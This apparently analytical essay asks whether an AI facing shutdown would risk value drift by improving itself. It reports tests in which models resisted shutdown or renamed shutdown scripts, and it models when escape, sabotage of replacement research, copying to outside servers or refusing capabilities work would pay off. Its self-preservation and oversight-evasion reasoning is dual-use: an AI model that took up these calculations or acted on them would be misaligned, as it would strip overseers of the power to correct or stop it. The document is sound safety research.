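Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown script so they could finish a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did this frequently, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Other models did it less often.

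Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this behaviour in a similar way. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request problems one at a time and submit its answers at the end. After its third request, it learned that asking for another problem would shut down the machine. Complying meant making that request, even though the shutdown would prevent the model from submitting its answers.

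| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warned in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| Same priority, but shutdown also means wiping and replacing the model | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the answers are submitted | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted any action other than compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early, so the 7 percent figure does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs. In the second version, some failures were more serious, such as trying to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run.

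The model seems to have resisted because it had two conflicting instructions. When it did not comply, it wrote in its reasoning about the need to finish the task or save its progress. It stopped resisting once the instructions made clear which task took priority, even though the threat to the model was more severe. With the same clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs for each version.

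The results also fit the idea of continuation value. If a model wants to keep running only to finish its task, continuing is worth nothing to it once it has submitted the answers, so it should then accept shutdown, as all three models did. A model that valued its own survival for other reasons would still have had a reason to avoid shutdown.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that a model could be both confused about its instructions and motivated to survive. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any unfinished task, so a model could resist for the reason safety researchers fear and still obey when someone explicitly tells it to stop. One reply distinguished a model that resists because shutdown would interrupt a particular task from one that has learned to preserve itself in general. The experiments support the first explanation but cannot rule out a weak form of the second.

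The effect also depends on how the instructions are worded. Palisade found that its own clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's instructions worked less well than its own. Operators may therefore get an unexpected result even when they think their instructions are clear.

Gemini may not have treated the threat as real. In the version with an advance warning, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 89 percent of the runs where it failed to comply. A model that treats the shutdown as part of a puzzle may look for a clever way around it because that seems to be what the tester wants.

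### Real incidents and the missing experiment

Incidents outside these tests could provide better evidence, because their consequences are real. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. That is a different goal from escaping termination, so the attack is not evidence of gambling for resurrection.

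None of the tests described here gives a threatened model an option that could change its own goals. In the coin game, the player risks money. The models that posted harmful memes or threatened an executive put other people at risk, but would have kept the same goals if they had succeeded. These tests therefore cannot show whether a model would accept value drift to avoid shutdown.

An experiment could test whether a model gambles for resurrection by giving it a long-term goal, offering it a way to become more capable, such as further training, and telling it how likely the training was to change that goal. In some runs the model would expect to keep operating, while in others it would expect to be shut down unless it improved. If the threat of shutdown made the model more willing to accept the same risk to its goal, that would be direct evidence of gambling for resurrection. Runs in which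 shutdown was certain whatever the model did would help show whether it was trying to avoid shutdown or just reacting to the threat.

The experiment would work only if the model had a goal that it would try to preserve. A goal that a researcher assigns in a prompt may be only a role, and a model might accept a change to it as easily as a new task. Researchers would therefore first need to check that the model rejects risky changes to its goal when nothing threatens it.

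## The argument that an AI facing shutdown would accept the risk of value drift

Without such an experiment, the case for expecting a threatened AI to risk changing its goals rests on reasoning about what it would want. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom later argued that AIs with very different goals would have reason to improve themselves, and expected them to protect their existing goals. These aims conflict if an AI can't be sure that improving itself will leave its goals unchanged.

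### Salib's case for caution

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an AI able to improve itself would fear the result for the same reasons that humans fear advanced AI. A stronger successor with different goals might compete with it for resources and resist being stopped. Salib adds that "fear" can be a metaphor, since the argument only requires that the AI act as if it were afraid.

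An AI may fail to pass on its values even if it trains its successor with the same rewards that trained it, so this method may not give it an advantage over human developers. Salib explains why with the example of an AI that makes paperclips. If the reward counts only the paperclips each system makes itself, the AI and its successor become rivals. If they share a single reward, they may still learn to want different things. Suppose the first AI learned to make paperclips by bending metal and came to value bending for its own sake. Its successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would see it as a failure.

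Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns a goal that went along with the reward in training but differs from it. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An AI could not easily copy a learned goal like this into a successor, because the goal is spread across billions of internal numbers that nobody knows how to read.

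Salib considers some safer kinds of self-improvement. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal were to maximise the amount of metal it bent itself, each copy would compete with it. It could also run on faster hardware, but this might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice. Running much faster might also change its goal.

Some readers objected that an AI that modifies itself is not creating a rival. Salib replied that the modified AI might still have different goals and would then want to keep them, so a mistake would be hard to undo. The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes a similar case for caution.

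### The order in which an AI gains three abilities

Salib does not claim that every AI would be cautious. An AI that cannot improve itself does not face the choice. One that can, but doesn't understand the risk, will go ahead without hesitating. An AI that can align a stronger system, or make sure it shares the AI's goals, has little to fear.

Salib expects AIs to understand the risk first, learn to improve themselves second, and solve alignment last. To understand the risk, an AI only has to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be an expert in machine learning. Alignment should be harder still, because there are many ways to build a capable AI and only a few produce the right goals. He points out that most people can follow the argument about risk, while very few can build a better AI and nobody has solved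 alignment.

If this order is right, an AI would stop improving itself at roughly human ability and wait until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that AI progress would then level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give humans a chance to solve alignment first. He was more cautious on Lawfare's podcast, saying the danger is somewhat lower if an AI learns to see the risk first.

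AIs may be able to solve alignment in steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that the first AIs as capable as humans might build a successor only slightly more capable than themselves, which they could still trust. If each generation could do the same, alignment and capability would advance together, and the AIs would have no reason to stop building successors.

### Gans's economic model

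The economist Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion before Salib, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He modelled an economy in which stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones own. An AI that wants to make paperclips starts with no strength. To gain some, it has to switch on a second AI that specialises in accumulating power. The second AI would soon be stronger than the first and would spend everything on becoming stronger still, so the first AI would make no paperclips. The first AI therefore leaves the second switched off. It does switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they cannot seize its resources.

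This result assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with narrower goals, and that it can gain power only through an AI built for that purpose. Gans accepts that the result could fail for a single AI that improved itself while keeping its original goals. He doubts that the paperclip AI could design the second AI to hand over what it seized, because the second AI could never be certain that its job was done and would keep gathering power just in case. Salib thinks Gans's assumptions are debatable and tries to make the case without them.

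In Gans's proof, the paperclip AI refuses to switch on a second AI because it would make no paperclips if it did and some if it refused. Gans does not discuss the case where its operators are certain to shut it down. It would then make no paperclips even if it refused, so it would lose its reason to refuse. Even a tiny chance that the second AI would hand over some resources would make switching it on worthwhile.

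### Rivals and replacement

Salib does consider outside pressure from competition. Humans keep developing AI despite the risks partly because they expect their rivals to do so, and AIs might end up in the same arms race. He thinks AIs could cooperate more easily than humans, because they might be able to inspect each other's code or predict what an exact copy of themselves would do, and because there might be only a few of them at first.

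Those AIs might also try to stop humans from building stronger systems, for example by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. Salib argues that they would have a selfish reason to do so, because humans who develop better models "are likely to stop wasting resources running the obsolete versions." He does not ask whether an AI that failed to stop this research would then reconsider improving itself.

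This matters because companies could use AIs to develop the models that replace them. Manheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that AIs should refuse this work because they would be building their own replacements rather than improving themselves, and the company discards each model when the next one is ready. A commenter on the post reported that misaligned AIs in a tabletop exercise refused to build superintelligences because they did not expect to control them. The exercise was a game, so it is little evidence of what real AIs would do.

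Refusing to improve itself may not save a model either. As Manheim acknowledges, a company could keep trying until a model agreed, or punish models that refused. A model that expected to be replaced whatever it did would have little to gain by refusing.

### When an AI would take the gamble

Suppose an AI can either wait or try to improve itself, and that improving itself would let it escape shutdown. It judges every outcome by the goals it has now:

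- W is the value of waiting and surviving.
- S is the value of being shut down.
- G is the value of improving itself with its goals intact.
- D is the value of improving itself with drifted goals.
- d is the chance of drift if it improves itself.
- q is the chance of shutdown if it waits.

It gambles when

(1 − d)G + dD > (1 − q)W + qS.

An AI with drifted goals might be perfectly happy with D, but the present AI makes the choice.

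As an illustration, suppose G is 100, W is 60, S and D are both 0, and the chance of drift is 70 percent. Improving itself is then worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 to the AI, and waiting is worth 60(1 − q), where q is the chance of shutdown. The AI prefers to wait if there is no chance of shutdown. It still waits if the chance is 25 percent, because waiting is then worth 45. Once the chance exceeds 50 percent, the AI prefers to improve itself, even though doing so will probably change its goals.

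| Chance of drift (d) | Value of improving itself | AI improves itself if the chance of shutdown is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | any value, even zero |
| 0.5 | 50 | above 17% |
| 0.7 | 30 | above 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | above 83% |
| 0.99 | 1 | above 98% |

If the chance of drift were 30 percent, the AI would improve itself even if nothing threatened it, so improving itself would not be gambling for resurrection. An AI that accepted a 99 percent chance of drift would be like the bank's owners, who would accept a bet with a one in a hundred chance of success.

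As with the bank, a more valuable future would not necessarily make the AI more cautious. If G and W were both ten times as large, it would still gamble whenever the chance of shutdown was above 50 percent. If only W rose, the AI would be more cautious. With W at 90, for example, it would gamble only if the chance of shutdown was above 67 percent. Operators might therefore reduce the temptation to gamble by letting an AI achieve more of what it wants without improving itself.

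Drift may also leave some of an AI's goals intact. In a forum thread, *does the hardness of ai alignment undermine foom* ("foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement), someone asked Salib's question and was told that an AI might accept the risk even without a very good chance of preserving all its goals, because a more powerful successor could still share the most important ones. If such a successor were worth 30 to the AI, the gamble would be worth 51, and the AI would take it at any chance of shutdown above 15 percent. The AI would be more cautious if it thought drift worse than shutdown, or if it expected someone else to pursue its goals after it was gone.

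### Who has made this argument

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. The version here combines Salib's account of why an AI would fear drift, his remark about obsolete models, and the economic idea of a payoff floor.

A commenter on Manheim's post came closest to stating this argument. The commenter generally agreed that stronger AIs would endanger earlier ones just as they endanger humans, but added that people might treat early AIs so badly that "they would rather gamble". If AIs keep learning as they work, each becomes different, and storing them all after they become obsolete could be expensive. The commenter didn't specify the conditions under which the gamble would be worthwhile.

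Kaj Sotala argued in 2018 that an AI might act against humans before it was confident of winning if waiting looked worse. He was considering the risk that the AI would be defeated, whereas the risk here is that it succeeds but no longer has the same goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that replacing alien goals with humane ones could be about as hard for an AI as building a new aligned AI from scratch. If so, an AI could not count on repairing its goals after they drifted, and it probably would no longer want to.

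### Whether the AI plans by its present goals

The inequality applies only to an AI that has reasonably stable goals, predicts the results of its choices and compares them. Present AIs may not be like this. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, tested whether language models would keep their preferences after examining them. They found that more capable models had less stable preferences, but this test covered only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Two models are too few to show a trend, and both are now old.

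Unstable goals would make an AI less cautious if it knew about them. Suppose an AI in the base case believed its goals had a 60 percent chance of drifting even if it waited. Waiting would then be worth only 24 to it, while improving itself would be worth 30, so it would choose to improve itself even without any threat of shutdown. An AI that didn't know its goals were unstable, or had no lasting goals, would not make this calculation.

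It also matters whether an AI cares about the world or about itself. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts that many misaligned AIs will either care about themselves or be unsure what they would value on reflection. An AI that mainly wanted to keep existing might not mind drift much. If surviving with drifted goals were worth 50 to it, improving itself would be worth 65, and it would choose to do so even without a threat of shutdown.

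The base case also assumes that the AI prefers surviving to being shut down. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay on because, in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Conitzer, who quotes Russell in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), discusses an exception. An AI whose main goal was to be shut down would have no reason to gamble for survival.

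Training could also remove an AI's caution. Another commenter on Manheim's post pointed out that companies will favour AIs that do productive research, which puts pressure on those AIs to believe that their methods for aligning successors work well. An AI trained this way might put the chance of drift at 30 percent when it was really 70. Its overconfidence would then lead it to improve itself whether or not it faced shutdown.

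### Whether it expects shutdown

The choice depends on what the AI believes about q, which may be very different from what its operators intend. One commenter on Manheim's post wrote that any model that sees replacement as death is "on death row by default". Such a model might think it almost certain that it will be shut down within several years.

How far ahead an AI has to worry about shutdown depends on its goal. An AI that only wants to finish a report this afternoon has no reason to worry about being shut down this evening or replaced next year. An AI that wants to reduce a city's electricity use for decades has to consider every replacement its operators might make in that time. Long-term goals therefore make the threat of shutdown more serious, but they also give the AI more to lose from value drift.

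An AI's incentive to gamble also depends on what triggers shutdown. If operators shut down only AIs that try to modify themselves without permission, an AI can stay safe by waiting, so q is low. If they shut down every AI that reaches a certain level of ability, waiting doesn't help, and an AI just below that level has more reason to gamble if it knows about the policy and expects to reach the level soon.

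An AI that expects shutdown may also have better options than improving itself. Suppose q is 90 percent in the base case, so that waiting is worth 6 and the gamble is worth 30. If the AI could lower q to 40 percent by secretly delaying its replacement, the delay would be worth 36, more than the gamble, and the AI would leave its goals alone. Salib described this kind of sabotage. An AI that is cautious about changing its own goals is therefore not necessarily safe for people.

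Commenters on Manheim's post suggested that an AI might instead accept shutdown but try to earn the gratitude of people who could revive it later, or achieve as much as it could in the time it had left. It could also bargain, as an American AI did in another tabletop game when it refused to do any more research on AI capabilities until people it trusted were in charge. An AI would have reason to choose self-improvement only if that were better than all of these options and better than waiting.

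### Whether it could improve itself in time

In the base case, improving itself always saves the AI. In practice, its operators might notice and stop it, or shut it down before it had finished. Let e be the chance that it improves itself and escapes. If being stopped is no worse for it than shutdown, the gamble is worth

e[(1 − d)G + dD] + (1 − e)S.

With the base numbers this is 30e. If e is 0.5, the AI gambles only when the chance of shutdown is above 75 percent, and if e is 0.2, only when it is above 90 percent. If shutdown is certain, the AI gambles whenever it has any chance of escape. Better monitoring therefore discourages an AI that might survive without gambling, but it discourages one facing certain shutdown only if it makes escape impossible.

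Retraining a large model takes time and a lot of computing power, which its operators normally control. An AI could rewrite the software around it or run extra copies of itself much faster, but these changes would probably improve it less and carry less risk of drift. If it could copy itself to a computer outside its operators' control, it might avoid shutdown without changing its goals at all. One commenter on Manheim's post noted that hiding on a secret server would not be a permanent solution. But it could give the AI time to improve itself more carefully. An AI would mainly be tempted to risk changing its goals if it could retrain itself but had no safer way to escape.

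A deadline could also increase the risk of drift. Suppose an AI could improve itself in ten small steps, each with a 3 percent chance of drift. Its goals would have about a 74 percent chance of surviving all ten, so in the base case it would take those steps even without a threat of shutdown. If it had time for only one large step with a 70 percent chance of drift, it would take it only if it thought shutdown more likely than not. Salib's prediction that AIs will stop improving themselves at roughly human ability is doubtful in both cases, because an AI with plenty of time may find a safe way to continue, and one with very little time may go ahead without one.

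The AIs that gamble may be the ones that misjudged the risk. A commenter on Manheim's post compared this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Suppose a hundred AIs each face a 40 percent chance of shutdown and a true 70 percent chance of drift if they improve themselves. Waiting is worth 36 and improving is worth 30, so they should all wait. But if one of them estimates the chance of drift at 60 percent, it will think improving is worth 40 and go ahead.

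## Where the comparison with banks, firms and leaders fails

The base case assumed that being shut down and surviving with drifted goals were both worth zero to the AI, so its payoff, like that of a bank's owners, could not fall below zero. It also assumed that shutdown was final and that the AI could improve itself before anyone stopped it. Each of these assumptions is more likely to hold for a bank than for an AI.

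### A drifted successor may be worse than shutdown

A bank's owners can ignore their creditors' losses, but an AI whose goals concern the state of the world has to count whatever its successor does to that world. In one of Salib's examples, a paperclip AI builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the steel AI begins taking apart the hardware its creator runs on. If the first AI cares only about paperclips it makes itself, this outcome is no worse than being shut down by its operators. If it cares how many paperclips exist, the outcome is much worse, because the steel AI will take the steel that human factories would have used to keep making paperclips after an ordinary shutdown.

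Suppose drift is worth −50 to the AI instead of zero, with the other numbers unchanged. Improving itself then has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5. Being shut down is worth zero, so the AI refuses the gamble even when shutdown is certain.

An AI can still gamble without an exact floor, though, if drift is only somewhat worse than shutdown.

| Value of drift (D) | Value of improving itself | AI gambles if the chance of shutdown is |
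|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | above 50% |
| −20 | 16 | above 73% |
| −40 | 2 | above 97% |
| −50 | −5 | never |

With a 70 percent chance of drift, D has to fall below about −43 before the temptation disappears completely.

For some AIs, a successor whose goals had drifted would still be no worse than shutdown, because it would merely neglect their goals. If an AI wants to prove theorems that nobody else is working on, a successor that prefers chess leaves them unproved, and so does shutdown. But if an AI wants to protect a forest, a successor could be worse than shutdown, because it might cut the forest down. An AI that cares about the world has most to fear from the largest improvements, because a much stronger successor could do more damage to whatever the first AI valued.

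Some human decision-makers also lack a clear floor on their losses. The theory fits a leader less well if he cares about his soldiers, because he counts losses that another leader would ignore.

### Stored copies and like-minded successors

Developers can store a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and run the model again later. Suppose this possibility makes shutdown worth 40 to the AI instead of zero. Waiting is then worth between 40 and 60, whatever the chance of shutdown, and improving itself is still worth 30, so the AI never gambles.

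The stored copy makes shutdown worth more to the AI only if the AI expects that someone might run it. If the AI could achieve its usual 60 after being restarted, valuing shutdown at 40 means expecting a two in three chance of being restarted. Even an AI facing certain shutdown would need at least an even chance of being restarted to prefer shutdown to the gamble.

A successor with similar goals could also make shutdown less of a loss for a model, even if that model never runs again. A little evidence suggests that this matters to current models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes fictional tests in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement did not share its values. Claude strongly preferred ethical means but turned to harmful ones when the tests offered no other option.

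Anthropic cited such behaviour as one reason for the commitments it announced in November 2025. It promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, though it did not promise to act on them. At the time, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

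Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and the company gave it a place to publish essays at the model's request. Anthropic did not promise the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI did less for GPT-4o. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 but continued to offer it to software developers. This keeps the model running for now but does not commit OpenAI to preserving it.

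Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights may not cover the AIs most likely to gamble, because a model that looked dangerous during testing might never be released or used much internally. Its developer might also have good reason to destroy the weights, since someone could steal them or the AI could copy them elsewhere. *Model weight preservation*, a blog post on the pledge, calls it a good precedent but questions how much storage alone helps a model.

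Storing an AI's weights can even encourage it to gamble, much as deposit insurance encourages banks to. Suppose a stored copy adds 20 to the value of both shutdown and drift, because people could restart the original after either. The gamble of improving itself is then worth 44, and the AI takes it once the chance of shutdown exceeds 40 percent, rather than 50 percent without a copy. If the AI keeps the 20 only by accepting shutdown, it gambles only when that chance exceeds 75 percent. Like a leader's safe exit, the offer to store weights works best if it expires when the AI refuses shutdown, but Anthropic's published pledge has no such condition.

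It is hard to tell how much current models value any of this. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models strongly dislike the prospect of retirement and newer ones dislike it much less. Starlight, who argues against the way companies retire models, suspects that the newer ones have adapted in an unhealthy way. The newer models may also have learned in training to sound calm, since Anthropic says it tries to train models to view being replaced more positively. A model's statements about retirement are therefore weak evidence of what it would do to avoid it.

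### Betting the goals themselves

A bank that gambles risks money. Its owners want money just as much afterwards, and they know whether they won. An AI that improves itself risks changing the goals it would use to judge the result. If those goals drifted, the resulting AI might sincerely count the change as a success.

The nearest human case is an organisation that changes its mission to survive. Sociologists call it "goal displacement" when rules or the organisation's survival replace its original purpose. Writers on charities and small lenders call a similar change "mission drift".

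Sheldon Messinger described a clear example in a 1955 study of the Townsend movement, which had campaigned in the 1930s for a generous pension for every American over 60. The movement lost most of its members after Congress created Social Security. Its leaders began selling products such as vitamins to raise money, and local clubs turned to social events. Messinger concluded that the leaders of a declining movement tend to keep the organisation going even if its mission is lost.

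Other organisations have refused to change. Joseph Gusfield's 1955 study of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union found that it kept demanding total abstinence after the United States repealed Prohibition, although it lost much of its middle-class support as a result. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), by Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm, examined whether lenders to the poor in 74 countries had drifted towards richer customers. The average loan had not grown across the industry, so drift was not general, although higher average profits were associated with larger loans.

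An organization that has largely achieved its goal gives up little by adopting another. The American foundation that paid for the development of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine turned to birth defects in 1958, three years after the vaccine proved effective. An AI that had finished its task would be in a similar position, but it would also have little reason to avoid shutdown.

These cases show that threatened organisations sometimes give up their goals, but they are a poor guide to what an AI would do. The people who decide to change a charity's mission keep their salaries, colleagues and status if it survives, so they may prefer a new mission to closure even if they care about the old one. An AI has a comparable motive only if it values its own existence apart from its goals. Organisations also tend to change in small steps, and founders or members can object along the way. If an AI retrained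 itself in one step, there might be nobody left who held the old goals and could object.

The Townsend leaders also chose a fairly safe way to survive, selling vitamins, and abandoned the mission, whereas the AI in the inequality accepts a high risk of drift for a chance to keep its goals and pursue them better.

### Careers, supervisors and something to lose

Most distressed American banks cut their risk. The likely reasons include managers' concern for their careers, supervision by regulators, and the value of staying in business. An AI facing shutdown would have some of these restraints only if people provided them.

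A bank manager may put their own career ahead of the owners' gain, but this conflict has no obvious counterpart for an AI deciding whether to change itself, because the AI is both manager and owner. It would face a similar conflict only if it needed help from other AIs that had nothing to gain from its escape and might report it.

Supervision has a closer counterpart in AI, because operators control the computers an AI runs on and can watch what it does. Just as regulators restrict a weak bank before closing it, operators could remove an AI's access to training systems before it had any reason to expect shutdown. Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4 suggests also giving a threatened model a legitimate way to object.

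Bank supervision works badly when examiners find losses too late, and AI developers may also miss warning signs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR could examine this only because Anthropic invited it to, while a bank examiner does not need an invitation.

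An AI's continuation value depends on how long it can expect to run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, while a bank's owners may expect decades of profit. Most models will be replaced however well they behave, so good behaviour preserves little for them. Two proposals are meant to change this, one by making AIs easier to satisfy and the other by giving them property or income to protect.

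### AIs that prefer a small sure payment

Thornley and MacAskill's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) starts from the same incentive that the bank's owners face. A misaligned AI that expects people to modify it or shut it down has little to lose by rebelling. The paper proposes paying AIs and training them to be risk-averse in resources, meaning that each extra dollar or hour of computing time matters less to the AI than the one before.

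They recommend a utility function of the form

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth, including expected future payments, and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. In their main example α is 0.01 per dollar. Having nothing is then worth 0 and owning the universe is worth almost exactly 1. This AI would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100.

Risk aversion alone would not stop the AI from gambling. If shutdown leaves it with nothing, a 30 percent chance of an enormous prize is still worth 0.3, which is more than 0. But a risk-averse AI would accept a very small payment instead of the gamble. The table applies the formula to an AI that can either accept shutdown for a payment or forfeit the payment and take the 30 percent chance.

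| Chance of being paid, as the AI sees it | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | about $36 |
| 51% | about $89 |
| 31% | about $343 |
| 30% or less | no payment is enough |

A risk-neutral AI would want nearly a third of the prize even if it were certain to be paid. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, a risk-averse AI has an even chance of rebelling successfully and sees a 51 percent chance that people will keep their promise to pay it. It cooperates for $394, or about 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments by 10 percent a year. If its risk aversion, α, were 10,000 times smaller, the price would rise to about $3.94 million, which Thornley and MacAskill think a developer could still afford for a very capable AI.

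Payment after shutdown is useful to an AI only if someone spends the money on its goals. A trust could do this, for instance by buying paperclips for an AI that values them. One arrangement that has been discussed is a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil AIs' reasonable requests.

Trust is the main weakness of the scheme. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, and they and their users will probably make fake offers in tests. Thornley and MacAskill reply that small sums are easy to pay reliably, so developers could build up a record of payment that AIs would recognise. They accept that no deal can hold back an AI that is nearly certain its gamble will succeed. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first and use their work to align the stronger ones.

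An AI can also be too risk-averse. One that cared only about near-certainty would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than earn $394 with a 51 percent chance. An AI that was extremely averse to disasters might also disobey any instruction that slightly raised the chance of one. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unrestricted goal such as maximising human welfare.

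Developers would also have to train the preference into a model and trust it to hold when the stakes are far larger than in training. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that risk aversion learned at low stakes partly carries over to very high ones. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a different method on four open models. They described a risk-averse character in plain language, including the formula, and trained each model to behave as if it were always given that description.

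The models became substantially more cautious, although they had not seen the test's multiple-choice format in training. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, the best versions of two models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, averaged over four kinds of test. Models trained directly on the original format did so 46 to 57 percent of the time. On the other two models, the simpler training did as well or better. The largest model refused every favourable bet in a test for excessive caution.

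All four AI models also showed a stronger preference for immediate reward. In the survival model, an agent near its limit is most willing to gamble when few rounds remain, so training that shortened an AI's horizon could undo some of the benefit. The gambles were imaginary, and none of the AI models faced shutdown.

Self-improvement is a further difficulty for this proposal, because an AI's risk aversion might drift when it changes itself. The first AI might accept $36 and stay as it is, but if it improved itself anyway, its successor might want far more.

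### Deals and legal rights

Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a legal way of giving AIs something to lose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They compared humans and misaligned AIs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off at peace. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for harm, each side could profit from trade and would lose that profit by attacking. An AI would also have more reason to believe a promise that a court could enforce than one backed only by a company's word.

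These rights would not necessarily discourage an AI that expects shutdown from gambling. Wages that end at shutdown make survival more valuable without making shutdown any better, so they could make the AI more willing to gamble, like the owners of a bank that regulators were certain to close. A deal therefore has to make shutdown less likely for an AI that behaves well, or leave it with something afterwards, such as property held for its purposes or a promise of revival.

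Property could also make AIs more dangerous. An AI with savings could rent computers and pay people to help it, which would make self-improvement easier. Thornley and MacAskill answer a similar objection by comparing paying AIs to a dictator supplying his generals with expensive wine. The generals already command troops, so the wine adds little to their power but may make them less eager for a coup. The analogy is more convincing for payments of 10 cents a day than for full economic rights, under which an AI could earn as much as its work was worth.

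The peace might not last either. People and AIs both gain from trade as long as each has something useful to offer the other. If one side became able to take what it wanted at little risk, the value of future trade might no longer restrain it. People could also repeal the rights, and an AI that expected this would value them less.

### How fast an AI could place the bet

A bank can sell its safe bonds and buy risky ones in a day, but to become much more capable, an AI needs a training run, which takes computers, time and, if its operators object, concealment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Anthropic had its own staff and data centres for this and no need to conceal the work.

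The best public evidence on how much AIs contribute to such work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

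Faster research by people using AI is still far from an AI improving itself. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, yet overall progress only roughly doubled. Either they overestimated the benefit or other parts of the work slowed progress. Humans remained in control. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. An AI that could not do this with its developer's help would be even less likely to do so in secret.

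This may change quickly. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role and found no major bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Changing an AI's dispositions is already much easier than making it more capable. Dhoot and colleagues altered their models' attitude to risk by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to each model and training for 500 steps on 960 prompts. An AI with brief access to a training system might therefore shift its own goals without becoming any better at escaping shutdown, taking on the risk of the gamble for almost none of the upside.

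An AI that already works on its successor could make small changes to data or code while its developer supplied the computers and the time, so it would not need to arrange a secret training run. The developer would then have to notice a few harmful changes among much legitimate work. But the AI could not easily test whether it had passed on the goals it wanted, because testing could draw attention to the changes.

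Anthropic has begun to slow this process. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said the wait could grow over time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company postponed early training of its next model by six weeks and was building systems to protect model weights from theft.

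A 14-day waiting period gives people time to examine a new model before it can influence the next one. It does less to guard against models already in use. During the wait, any AI help with the next model has to come from these older models, which are closer to being replaced and may have more reason to gamble.
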